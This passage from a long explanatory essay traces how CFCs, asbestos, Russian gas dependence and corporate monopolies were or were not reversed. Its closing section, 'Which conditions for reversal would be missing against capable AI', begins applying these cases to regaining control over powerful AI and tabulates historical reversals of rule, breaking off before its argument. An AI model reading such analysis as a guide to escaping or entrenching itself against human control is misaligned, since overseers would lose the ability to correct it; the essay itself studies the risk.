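The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can repeat the reaction many thousands of times. Molina and Rowland predicted that CFCs would thin the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light.

Nobody had yet observed this. Makers called the idea unproven, and DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if science showed a threat to health. American consumers began to avoid spray cans, which had cheap alternatives, and the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Refrigerators and air conditioners were harder to change. DuPont worked on substitutes but largely gave up around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes looked certain to cost more.

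In May 1985, three scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the mid-1970s. No model had predicted such a large loss. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, in which industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They signed before scientists had confirmed the cause of the ozone hole. Crucial measurements, taken that same month from aircraft flying into the hole, showed that ozone was lowest where chlorine compounds were most concentrated. The following March, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

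DuPont's decision was easier than Ethyl's would have been. CFCs provided only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, whereas Ethyl had been founded to sell a single additive. DuPont also expected to sell substitutes, so it could gain from a ban. The substitutes cost more than CFCs and would find few buyers unless every country restricted CFCs. But DuPont had opposed controls for most of the preceding decade, so the prospect of regulation probably led to the substitutes rather than the other way round.

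A country that stayed outside the Montreal Protocol could have attracted the factories that members closed. The negotiators prevented this by requiring members to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members lose little trade under such a rule when a treaty has few members, but a great deal once most of their customers have joined. This created a network effect, in which each new member gave the remaining non-members more reason to join.

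Poorer countries objected to the Montreal Protocol on the grounds that rich countries had damaged the ozone layer and would now profit from selling substitutes for CFCs. In 1990 the treaty's members set up a fund to pay for poorer countries to switch to substitutes, and it has since spent more than $4 billion. They also gave poorer countries at least ten years longer than industrial countries to make the change. China and India joined soon afterwards, and every UN member state has now joined. Industrial countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996, and the others did so by 2010.

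The only serious test of enforcement so far began in 2018, when scientists reported that emissions of one important CFC had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government inspected factories and increased penalties, and emissions soon fell again.

CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer is taking far longer to recover than the industry took to disappear. According to the scientific assessment that the treaty's members received in 2022, ozone is expected to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Many of the substitutes for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the members agreed to phase those down too.

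### Why people still mine asbestos

Scientists understood the danger of asbestos long before they suspected CFCs, yet companies still mine more than a million tonnes of it a year. Asbestos fibres resist fire and strengthen cement, but they also lodge in the lungs, where they can cause scarring and cancer. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, described the harm to workers in 1898. In 1930 a British government study of 363 asbestos textile workers found scarred lungs in a quarter of them, including four fifths of those who had done the work for twenty years or more. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears decades after exposure.

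The long delay between exposure and illness helped asbestos manufacturers. If a worker left the factory in 1940 and fell ill in 1965, his employer could blame something else. Some companies also kept medical findings from their workers. After American courts began to award damages in the 1970s, Johns-Manville, the largest American manufacturer, faced so many claims that it sought bankruptcy protection in 1982.

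Court cases, public fear and bans have since ended most uses of asbestos in rich countries. More than seventy countries have banned it. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a ban in 1989, but a federal appeals court overturned most of it two years later because the agency had not shown that milder rules would fail. The agency did not ban chrysotile, the only kind still in commercial use in the US, until 2024, when Americans were using very little of it.

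World asbestos output has dropped from nearly 5 million tonnes a year in the late 1970s to between 1 and 1.5 million in recent years. Russia mines about half of this, and Kazakhstan, China and Brazil produce almost all the rest. India is the largest importer and uses it mainly in cement roofing for poorer households. Other fibres can strengthen cement, but they usually cost somewhat more. Producers say that people can use chrysotile asbestos safely if they control the dust, but this seems unlikely to protect someone who saws a roofing sheet in a village. The World Health Organization rejects the producers' claim and estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year.

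Governments have tried since 2006 to add chrysotile asbestos to the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. Exporters would then need the informed consent of the importing country, though the trade would not be banned. The treaty's members decide on listings by consensus, so a few of them, including Russia and Kazakhstan, have repeatedly blocked this one. Canada also blocked it until 2012, when it changed its position after its last mines had closed rather than after any new discovery about health.

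### What a date cannot do

The time from an early warning to the end of legal sales differs greatly among these products:

| Product | Early warning | End of most legal use | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 2021 | 99 |
| CFCs | 1974 | 2010 | 36 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | none by 2026 | 128 so far |

The strength of the evidence does not explain the order in which these products were phased out. The case against asbestos was strong by 1930, while governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the basis of a theory and a hole in the ozone layer that scientists had not yet explained. But some evidence was necessary. The regulators who reviewed leaded gasoline in 1926 had only a short study of drivers and garage workers, and Ethyl used their uncertainty to defend the product for decades.

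Having a substitute was not enough to keep a hazardous product off the market, since ethanol was available before leaded petrol went on sale. Substitutes mattered more when an influential company wanted them. General Motors needed unleaded fuel for its catalytic converters, and DuPont had new refrigerants to sell. Asbestos mining companies have no comparable product to switch to, because other industries make the competing fibres.

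The cases differed most in how much power anyone had over the manufacturers. American judges and regulators could force Ethyl to reduce its sales in the United States but not in Algeria. The Montreal Protocol's members could shut a country out of most of the world's refrigerator market, and they had a reason to do so because CFCs made in any country thin the ozone layer over every country. Asbestos mainly harms the people who mine, install and live with it, so governments that have already banned it have less reason to confront Russia over the harm to Indian builders.

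Governments set deadlines for all these phase-outs, but companies had more reason to ignore them than Swedish drivers had to ignore theirs. A driver who ignored Sweden's change endangered himself, whereas a chemical company that ignores a deadline can make more money than before because its law-abiding competitors have left the market. The Chinese factories that kept using a banned CFC did so because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives, and they stopped only after foreign scientists detected the gas and officials inspected the plants.

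## Europe's break with Russian gas

In 2022 Russia cut off gas to most of its European customers while they still wanted to buy it, whereas the makers of leaded petrol and asbestos kept selling for as long as governments let them. Russia's share of the European Union's gas imports fell from about 45 percent before the war in Ukraine to about 12 percent in 2025, according to Industriemagazin's *Europa zahlt Milliarden für russisches LNG* (2026).

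### Pipelines, contracts and storage

A gas pipeline ties the seller to the buyer, since neither can easily use it to trade with anyone else. The companies at each end therefore signed contracts that often ran for 20 years or more. Many contained "take-or-pay" clauses, which made the buyer pay for a minimum quantity even if it did not want the gas. In 2021 Russia sent the EU about 155 billion cubic metres (bcm) of gas, according to the International Energy Agency. Most of it came by pipeline through Ukraine and Belarus or under the Baltic Sea, where Nord Stream 1 ran directly to Germany.

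Gas provided 26.7 percent of Germany's primary energy that year, and 55 percent of that gas was Russian, according to *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023). Russian gas therefore provided about 15 percent of the country's primary energy. Germany had no terminal for unloading liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Gazprom, Russia's state-controlled exporter, owned Germany's largest gas storage site.

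Europeans had good reason to see the danger of relying on Russian gas. When Russia cut off gas passing through Ukraine in January 2009, 18 EU members lost supplies, and some received nothing for nearly 14 days, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/261* (2026). Lithuania leased a floating LNG terminal in 2014, and several countries changed their pipelines so that gas could also flow eastward. But Germany opened Nord Stream 1 in 2011 and then supported a second pipeline beside it. Russian gas was cheap, and German governments chose not to pay for alternatives they could have afforded.

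### The German dispute over an embargo

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned Russian coal and most Russian oil but not gas. Germans argued about whether their economy could survive without it. *What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that a sudden stop of Russian energy imports would reduce German GDP by 0.5 to 3 percent in the short run, compared with the 4.5 percent drop caused by the pandemic in 2020.

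Chancellor Olaf Scholz called relying on such models "irresponsible" and warned that "entire branches of industry would have to shut down", as Marginal Revolution's *Substitutes Are Everywhere* (2023) recounts. Martin Brudermüller, head of the chemical company BASF, asked whether Germans wanted to knowingly destroy their entire economy. Germany's central bank expected a loss of up to 5 percent of GDP, while a consultancy working for Bavarian employers estimated 12.7 percent.

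Much of the disagreement concerned how easily an economy can replace gas. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0.1, a 10 percent rise in the price of gas relative to other inputs makes users burn about 1 percent less gas for each unit of those inputs. Suppose gas accounts for 1 percent of an economy's spending and the supply drops to a fraction *g* of its old level. In a standard model, output then becomes this fraction of what it was:

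*Y* = [0.01 × *g*^((σ−1)/σ) + 0.99]^(σ/(σ−1))

If the economy loses 30 percent of its gas, *g* is 0.7, and the loss of output depends enormously on σ:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 0.4% |

Executives knew their own factories, where σ, the elasticity of substitution, can be close to zero. A plant that makes ammonia from gas cannot switch to another input at short notice, but the country can import ammonia and use its remaining gas elsewhere. Bachmann and colleagues included such changes along the production chain, so they expected a smaller loss than a tally of the factories that would have to close would suggest.

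### How Europe replaced the gas

Russia itself then began cutting off the gas. It demanded payment in roubles, and in April 2022 it stopped supplying Poland and Bulgaria, which had refused. Gazprom reduced the flow through Nord Stream 1 to 40 percent of capacity in June and 20 percent in July, then stopped it at the end of August. On 26 September explosions wrecked both pipes of Nord Stream 1 and one of the two pipes of Nord Stream 2, which had never opened. German investigators later blamed a group of Ukrainians, while Ukraine's government denied involvement. The explosions did not reduce supply, since Nord Stream 1 was already idle, but they made it much harder for Germany to return to Russian gas.

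The benchmark European gas price, usually around €20 per megawatt-hour in the previous decade, closed at about €339 on 26 August 2022. European buyers had helped push it up by buying at almost any price, because a new EU law required member states to have their gas stores 80 percent full by November. The stores were about 95 percent full by mid-November.

Russian pipeline deliveries to the EU fell by about 80 bcm in 2022. LNG replaced more than half of this, and American LNG deliveries rose from about 22 to 56 bcm. Norway increased its output and became the EU's largest supplier. Floating terminals let countries import LNG without waiting years for permanent terminals. Germany opened its first floating terminal in December, ten months after the invasion.

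The EU used 55 billion cubic metres less gas in 2022 than in 2021, a drop of 13 percent. The International Energy Agency attributed roughly a third of the drop to mild weather. Households also turned down their heating, and factories switched fuels or reduced production.

EU governments allocated or earmarked about €540 billion to protect consumers between September 2021 and mid-2023, or some €1,200 per inhabitant, according to the Brussels think tank Bruegel. Germany accounted for €158 billion. It also had to nationalize Uniper, its largest gas importer, which was losing money on every unit it bought to replace Russian gas.

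Germany designed its main gas subsidy so that people would still save gas. For example, if a household had used 20,000 kilowatt-hours in the previous year and now faced a price of 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the state paid the difference between that price and 12 cents on 80 percent of the old consumption. This came to €1,280, however much gas the household now used. If it cut its use by 5,000 kilowatt-hours, it saved the full market price of that gas, €1,000. Under a simple price cap of 12 cents, the same cut would have saved €600.

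### Which forecast was right

German output shrank by roughly half a percent over the winter of 2022–23, far from the collapse that Scholz and Brudermüller had warned of, and nobody had to ration gas. *Discussion of The Power of Substitution* (Hassan, 2023), which responds to the later study by Moll and colleagues, concludes that the economists' forecasts were right and that the loss of gas may have been a major shock for BASF but not for the whole economy. Hassan adds that "good policy" was essential, because the forecasting models assume that governments let prices give people a reason to save gas. Bachmann and colleagues had advised the German government to commit to high gas prices for an extended period.

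The forecast was for a sudden stop in the spring, but Russia cut off the gas in steps over the summer, which gave Germany five more months to fill its stores. ECONtribute's *How Germany Made It Through Winter Without Russian Gas* (2023) reports that Moritz Schularick, one of the original forecasters, and his colleagues think Germany could have withstood a stop from April too. German stores were still about 64 percent full when the winter ended, which supports their view, though some of that gas was Russian gas delivered after April, and a cold winter would have left much less.

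The lasting damage is harder to measure. Germany's economy hardly grew in the following years, and its energy-intensive industries produced considerably less than before the war. High interest rates and Chinese competition also hurt them, so the gas cut-off was only part of the cause. The EU's total output grew by about 3.5 percent in 2022 and slightly in 2023, so the regulation exaggerates when it describes a "deep economic crisis" with shrinking output in many EU countries.

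Moll and colleagues call the failure to impose sanctions sooner a "major missed opportunity" to stand up to Russia. It is uncertain whether an earlier embargo would have changed the war, but exaggerated estimates of switching costs helped keep Germany buying Russian gas for as long as Russia would sell it.

### Why it took months and who else paid

Europe could replace the gas quickly because other countries already produced and shipped LNG, so no European government had to invent anything or wait for new gas fields. Europe could also outbid most other buyers, and the invasion made voters more willing to accept the expense. It was also lucky that the winter was mild and that China bought about a fifth less LNG in 2022 than in 2021, largely because lockdowns had slowed China's economy.

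World LNG production could not grow nearly as fast as European demand, so much of Europe's extra supply was gas that other countries would have bought. Pakistan asked for offers of ten cargoes in July 2022 and received none. Bangladesh stopped buying LNG for immediate delivery that summer and rationed electricity. Europe's move away from Russian gas therefore contributed to blackouts in countries that were not involved in the dispute.

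### The EU's ban

The EU's pipeline imports did not stop completely in 2022, and Russian LNG kept arriving. After Russian gas stopped flowing through Ukraine at the start of 2025, TurkStream, which runs under the Black Sea to Turkey, was the only pipeline still carrying it to the EU. In January 2026 the EU finally passed a law to end the remaining imports in stages:

| Date | Imports that become illegal |
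|---|---|
| 18 March 2026 | gas under contracts signed after 17 June 2025 |
| 25 April 2026 | LNG under older short-term contracts |
| 17 June 2026 | pipeline gas under older short-term contracts |
| 1 January 2027 | LNG under older long-term contracts |
| 30 September 2027 | pipeline gas under older long-term contracts |

Countries that struggle to fill their gas storage may get until 1 November 2027 to stop importing Russian pipeline gas. In an emergency, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can suspend the ban for up to four weeks at a time. Companies that break the ban face fines of at least 3.5 percent of their worldwide turnover or other large penalties, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgium under pressure as EU gives final green light* (2026).

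The European Union's regulation also declares the ban a sovereign act beyond the importers' control. This should help importers argue that their old take-or-pay contracts no longer oblige them to pay Gazprom or other Russian sellers for gas they are banned from importing.

Hungary and Slovakia voted against the law and Bulgaria abstained, TradingPedia's *EU Confirms Phase-Out Plan for Russian Gas Imports* (2026) reports. Sanctions require every member's consent, so the EU passed the ban as an ordinary law, which needs only a large majority. Hungary and Slovakia both sued. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, argues that the ban required unanimity and says the EU's Court of Justice has agreed to give Slovakia's case priority (TASR's *Fico*). He hopes for a ruling in 2027. Both cases were still pending in November 2026 and the ban remained in force, according to the Russian state agency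 ПРАЙМ's *Суд ЕС более полугода рассматривает иски против запрета газа из России* (2026).

Slovakia still gets Russian gas through TurkStream under an exception for landlocked countries. Its objection to breaking with Russian gas is partly about cost, since a French company can order LNG from another seller more easily than a Slovak one can reroute a pipeline.

### A new crisis and a new supplier

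The last stages of the ban coincide with another gas shortage. In March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan, the main LNG complex in Qatar, which had provided about 19 percent of the world's LNG exports. Voloshin (*No easy heat*, 2026) reports that Qatar shipped only 18 cargoes in six months, compared with 509 a year earlier, and that the European gas price passed €100 on 28 October. On 3 December the price was about €84, and EU gas stores were 64 percent full, compared with a seasonal norm of 83 percent (TradingPedia, *EU Gas Drops ~4% Below €84 as LNG Supply Eases Risk*, 2026).

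European companies have responded partly by buying more Russian gas while they still can. From January to May 2026, pipeline imports from Russia rose by 7 percent and LNG imports by 11 percent, according to EU regulators' figures in Fakti.bg's *The Times* (2026). In the first eleven months of the year, the EU spent about €10.2 billion on LNG from Yamal, a project in the Russian Arctic, around €3 billion more than in all of 2025 (Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026)). The campaign group Urgewald estimated these sums by multiplying the quantities shipped by benchmark prices, so they may differ from what buyers paid. Higher prices explain most of the increase, since the quantity grew by only 6.3 percent in the first ten months.

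Russia depends on this trade as well. EU ports took 81 percent of Yamal's deliveries in those eleven months, according to Antena 3's *Europa a cumpărat gaz natural lichefiat din Rusia* (2026). Yamal's owner, Novatek, has found a new customer in Vietnam, but a full year of that contract covers less than half the gas EU ports were due to receive in November. Winter ice blocks the direct route to Asia, and the longer voyages occupy scarce ice-class tankers for more time. Some of Yamal's gas may therefore reach no buyer next year, which would raise prices for everyone.

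A Commission spokeswoman said in late November that the phase-out was going ahead (BlackSeaNews' *Зворотний відлік розпочався. Єврокомісія підтвердила повну відмову ЄС від російського газу*). Poorer importers are again giving way to richer ones. Several Asian countries are replacing some of their gas with coal, according to Soha's *Giá LNG toàn cầu cao nhất trong 4 năm* (2026).

Europe has also come to rely on the United States. American companies supplied about €24.2 billion of the EU's €46.0 billion of LNG imports in 2025, according to Particle News' *EU sets permanent 2027 cutoff for Russian gas* (2026). LNG made up 45 percent of all EU gas imports, so the United States supplied roughly a quarter of the total, compared with Russia's 45 percent in 2021. Many private American companies export LNG, and a buyer that pays enough can replace a missing cargo from elsewhere, which it could not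 do with gas piped from Siberia. But the American government can restrict exports or use them in bargaining. In a July 2025 trade deal, the EU said it would buy $750 billion of American energy over three years to avoid higher tariffs. Washington has since proposed restoring Russian gas supplies to Europe as part of a peace plan for Ukraine, Voloshin reports.

Alexander Kirk of Urgewald warns that changing suppliers leaves households exposed to price spikes and foreign political pressure (Інше ТВ's *ЄС збільшив витрати на російський арктичний СПГ до €8,7 млрд напередодні заборони* (2026)). He favors insulating homes and installing heat pumps instead. EU gas demand is about 20 percent below its level before the 2022 crisis, which makes the EU less dependent on every supplier. Part of that drop is due to renewable energy, and part is due to factories closing because they could not afford the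 gas.

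## Court-ordered break-ups of monopolies

Unlike Gazprom's European buyers, who could get gas from other companies, a monopoly's customers have no other seller. A government that wants to give them a choice may ask a court to break the company up. American courts do this under the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids a company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors but does not ban monopoly itself.

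A break-up forces a company to sell part of its business or turn that part into an independent firm. Conduct rules leave the company whole but restrict its behavior, for example by forbidding exclusive contracts. The company can still profit from hindering its competitors, so someone has to keep monitoring it. A break-up can remove that motive, but it is harder to carry out, and harder to undo if it was a mistake.

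### Standard Oil

By about 1880, John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined roughly 90 percent of American oil. It was an efficient refiner, but it also got secret discounts from railways and bought many competitors that could not match its costs. In 1892 Ohio's supreme court ordered the company's Ohio branch to leave the trust through which Rockefeller and his partners ran businesses in several states. They later put the businesses under a parent company in New Jersey, where the law allowed it.

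The federal government, which could pursue Standard Oil in every state, sued in 1906. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to break the company up. The parent company had six months to hand its shares in 33 subsidiaries to its own shareholders, which left 34 separate companies. Someone who owned 1 percent of the parent received 1 percent of its stake in each subsidiary. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the parent, so he became a leading shareholder in all of them.

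Shares in most of the successor companies roughly doubled in price within a year. Car owners were buying more petrol every year and investors could now see how profitable each company was, so the rise does not prove that the monopoly had survived. But the break-up did not bring much competition at first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an agency founded in 1914 to police competition, found that in 1915 the successors still sold mainly in separate territories, and it blamed this on their common owners.

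Independence had a clearer effect on technology. William Burton, a chemist at Standard's Indiana company, had found a way to get about twice as much petrol from a barrel of oil. The New York headquarters had refused to pay for the equipment because the process looked dangerous. After the break-up, the Indiana company went ahead, and its new plant opened in 1913.

Standard's share of American refining had already fallen to about 64 percent by 1911. Drillers had found huge oilfields in Texas in 1901, and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up around them. Some of the successors later recombined. The New Jersey and New York companies became Exxon and Mobil, which merged in 1999, and BP bought several others. None regained Standard's old position, and ExxonMobil competes with Chevron, which descends from Standard's California company.

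### AT&T

The telephone company AT&T had about a million employees when the Justice Department sued it in 1974. It provided nearly all long-distance service and owned a manufacturer, the research centre Bell Labs and the local networks that served around four fifths of American telephones. Microwave radio let new companies such as MCI carry long-distance calls without laying cables across the country, but they still needed AT&T's local networks to reach their customers.

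Suppose AT&T charges 25 cents for a minute of long distance and spends 10 cents on the long-distance line and 5 cents on the local connection. If MCI wins the call and pays AT&T 5 cents for the connection, AT&T loses its 10-cent profit. It can keep that profit by refusing MCI a connection or providing a bad one. A separate local company that charges 6 cents for each connection earns 1 cent no matter who carries the call, so it has no reason to favour AT&T.

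AT&T and the US Justice Department settled their antitrust case in January 1982, and on 1 January 1984 AT&T gave up its local service. Its 22 local companies became seven independent regional ones, which had to offer every long-distance company an equally good connection. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to 48 percent in 1996. The break-up counts as a reversal in the sense used here because telephone users could now choose their long-distance company, though most still had only one local company.

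Long-distance prices fell by 40 percent or more after inflation by the early 1990s, but much of the drop came from lower connection fees rather than competition. Regulators had long kept local service cheap by making long-distance companies pay high fees to connect their calls. They then cut those fees and added a monthly charge to local bills, which reached $3.50 in 1989. If calls became 10 cents a minute cheaper, a household had to call for more than 35 minutes a month to come out ahead. The economists William Taylor and Lester Taylor found in 1993 that the lower fees could account for essentially all of the drop.

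The evidence on innovation is more favourable. The economists Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer later estimated that the break-up raised American patenting in telecommunications by about 19 percent, mostly because of companies outside the old AT&T system. Patents are an imperfect measure of innovation, and patent counts would miss part of the loss if Bell Labs, which had invented the transistor, did less basic research because of the break-up.

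Congress replaced the settlement's restrictions with a new law in 1996, and the regional companies began to merge. One of them, SBC, bought two others, then bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. It bought a third regional company in 2006. Two more merged and became Verizon, and the seventh is now part of Lumen. These mergers did not restore the old monopoly, since by then people could also make calls by mobile phone, over cable or over the internet.

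### Microsoft's escape

In June 2000 federal judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for the Windows operating system and one for its other software. Windows ran on more than nine in ten personal computers, and Jackson had found that Microsoft illegally protected this monopoly, partly by making it hard for computer makers to promote Netscape's rival web browser.

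An appeals court overturned the break-up in June 2001 but agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. Jackson had not held a hearing on the remedy, and he had given reporters his opinion of the company during the case. The court also said that a judge should break up a company only with clear evidence that its illegal conduct, rather than a good product, had kept it dominant. By then George W. Bush had become president, and his Justice Department dropped the request for a break-up. Microsoft instead accepted rules on its conduct, which lasted until 2011.

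### Google, Meta and competition from AI

Courts have since applied the test from Microsoft's appeal in Google's favor twice. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally kept its monopoly in internet search by paying phone makers, browser developers and others to make Google the default search engine. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. The Justice Department asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and perhaps later its Android phone software.

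Mehta refused both requests in September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) explains that Google's illegal contracts and the quality of its search engine both helped keep it dominant. More than 80 percent of Chrome's users were outside the United States, and the browser relied so heavily on Google's other systems that a sale would be "incredibly messy and highly risky". The government's own expert expected the sale to move only about 7 percent of the market to competitors. Mehta instead banned exclusive contracts for six years and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors.

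Growing competition from AI firms such as OpenAI had little to do with Mehta's decision not to make Google sell Chrome, although Outlook Business' *Google Wins US Ad Tech Antitrust Case, Avoids Forced AdX Sale* gives it as the reason. It mattered much more when he decided whether Google could keep paying to be the default search engine. A ban on payments might have opened the market, but Mehta feared that it would hurt phone makers and small browsers. It could also have helped Google at first, because Apple might have kept Google as the default without being paid. He was more willing to let the payments continue because AI companies had raised enough money to compete with Google for these deals. He also extended the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's own AI products, so that it could not dominate chatbots in the same way.

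Mehta was relying on what AI companies might do in the future, since he did not think AI had already ended Google's dominance. An Apple executive testified that Google searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. But Google's AI summaries had increased searches in the United States by 1.5 to 2 percent, and Microsoft had added AI to its search engine without, as far as Mehta knew, gaining market share.

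Both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing its advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). Academics and competitors say Mehta's remedies leave Google able to dominate both search and AI (Koenig, *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ*, 2026). In October the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*, 2026).

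Google's advertising business looked easier to divide. In April 2025 another judge, Leonie Brinkema, found that Google had illegal monopolies in two tools that websites use to sell advertising space, and had illegally tied them together. One was the server that manages the space, and the other was AdX, the exchange that auctions it. Google had acquired the server by buying another company in 2008, and merged the two tools into one product in 2018. It had offered to sell AdX to settle a European investigation, though it said the American government was asking for something different.

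In September 2026 Brinkema nevertheless called a break-up "neither realistic nor needed", as the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case* reports. Google must instead stop tying the tools together and let competing servers receive AdX's bids on equal terms. A monitor with access to Google's source code will check that it complies. The government's expert estimated that ending just one of Google's pricing rules would cut AdX's fee from 20 percent to about 16.6 percent.

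The European Commission believes that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the problem (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). Montoya argues that Brinkema's and Mehta's rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies (2026, *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*). Google said it would appeal Brinkema's finding that it broke the law, and the Justice Department did not rule out appealing the refusal to order a sale.

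The case against Meta failed before any judge considered a remedy. The FTC sued in 2020 to undo Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, both of which it had allowed at the time. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta currently had a monopoly, because the law it sued under covers only a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the rules. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) puts Meta's share of the time people spend on apps like Facebook and Instagram at about 30 percent if the market includes TikTok and YouTube, and at no more than 54 percent without YouTube.

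AI affected the Meta case through video recommendations rather than chatbots. TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with software that picked videos by strangers to suit each viewer, and Meta copied the approach. By 2025, content from friends accounted for only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. Judge Boasberg concluded that the two apps now competed directly with TikTok.

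The FTC has appealed, and an official told reporters that Boasberg's approach let him "sweep [Meta's] misconduct under the rug" (Gulf News' *Monopoly case*). The antitrust professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth says that measuring the market as it is today, rather than in 2020, was "not inevitable" (Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals*). Boasberg's rule rewards a company for outlasting a lawsuit, but if TikTok already gives people a real alternative, making Meta sell Instagram would help them less than it might have in 2012.

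### What a court needs to break up a company

A break-up requires an authority that the company cannot defeat or escape. Standard Oil could escape Ohio's order by reorganizing in New Jersey, but it could not escape a federal order. Rockefeller's wealth consisted largely of shares and property rights that the courts enforced, so he could not defy the courts and keep his wealth. Slaveholders in Britain's colonies likewise needed the protection of the state that abolished slavery. The break-up also left Rockefeller richer, so he had little reason to resist.

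The government also has to be willing to use its power. Even when no court would block a break-up, a government that depends on a company has a reason not to pursue one. In 1981 the Defense Department wanted the AT&T case dropped because the armed forces relied on the company's unified network. William Baxter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, refused to drop it.

A court also needs a business it can divide. Standard Oil and AT&T ran their operations through separate subsidiaries, many with their own managers and accounts. Microsoft, Chrome and AdX had no such existing boundaries. A company can make itself harder to break up by combining its products, as Google did with its advertising tools five years before the government sued.

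| Case | Suit filed | Decision on a break-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 1906 | 1911 | 34 companies |
| AT&T | 1974 | 1982 | local service separated in 1984 |
| Microsoft | 1998 | 2001 | order overturned |
| Google search | 2020 | 2025 | sale of Chrome refused; appeals pending |
| Google advertising | 2023 | 2026 | sale of AdX refused |
| Meta | 2020 | 2025 | FTC lost; appeal pending |

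These cases took three to seven years to decide. The market can change a great deal in that time, so a remedy designed for the old market may be useless or unnecessary.

### Whether new technology did more

Some economists think new technology ends monopolies more reliably than courts do. Standard Oil was losing ground to Texas oil before its 1911 break-up. Microsoft kept Windows, but smartphones and the web later made it much less important. The government sued IBM, the dominant computer maker, in 1969 and dropped the case in January 1982. IBM had introduced its personal computer five months earlier, and other companies soon took most of the personal computer market.

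However, lawsuits may have helped new technology spread. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates said in 2019 that the antitrust case against Microsoft had distracted him so much that the company lost the market for phone software to Google's Android. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but a company under investigation also has good reason to be careful with young competitors, as Google was then.

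AT&T is the best evidence that technology alone may not be enough to end a monopoly. Microwave radio could carry MCI's calls across the country, but AT&T controlled the last few miles to each home. Somebody had to force AT&T to connect its competitors, though that did not necessarily require a break-up. Canada opened long distance to competition in 1992 without splitting Bell Canada, and prices fell there too. But this does not prove that American regulators could have managed without the break-up. They had struggled for years to make AT&T cooperate, and Canada acted eight years after the AT&T break-up, when the American example had already shown that competition could work.

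New technology had not weakened Google's dominance of search by the time Mehta ruled. Google's share of American searches grew from 80 percent in 2009 to 89 percent in 2020, even as smartphones changed how people used the internet. Mehta was willing to wait for AI companies to weaken Google's position, but he said he would reconsider banning payments if his other remedies did not restore competition.

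## Which conditions for reversal would be missing against capable AI

Standard Oil's owners obeyed the courts because their wealth depended on the law. Other systems of control ended for other reasons, which the table below sorts by condition. Many entries are judgments of degree.

| Case | Rulers depended on the ruled | Soldiers or officials defected | Outside power | Power gap closed | Rulers split or changed course | Result |
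|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | yes | yes | Spain, Britain | partly | yes | reversal |
| Demerara, 1823 | yes | no | none | no | no | revolt crushed |
| British colonial slavery, 1833 | yes | no | Parliament, over the owners | no | no | reversal |
| Yuan China, 1368 | yes | partly | none | already small | yes | reversal |
| Qing China, 1912 | yes | yes | none | yes | yes | reversal |
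| Native nations in North America and Australia | rarely | no | none after 1814 | no | partly | partial reversal |
| Occupied Europe, 1944–45 | yes | few, and late | Allied armies | no | no | reversal |
| British India, 1947 | yes | partly | indirectly | no | yes | reversal |
| Northern Vietnam, 1954 | partly | no | China | partly | yes | reversal |
| Beijing, 1989 | yes | few | none | no | briefly | protest crushed |
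| East Germany, 1989 | yes | yes | Soviet support withdrawn | no | yes | reversal |
| South Africa, 1994 | yes | no | partly | no | yes | political reversal |

In all nine full reversals, the rulers depended at least partly on the people they ruled. The rulers in Demerara and Beijing did too, but the nine reversals also involved an outside power, or rulers who split or changed course. These cases are not a random sample, so the pattern is only suggestive.

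Technologies and monopolies depended on different conditions:

| Case | Substitute | Who could impose a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern US railway gauge | yes | railway cartel | changed in 36 hours |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | yes | parliament | changed in one morning |
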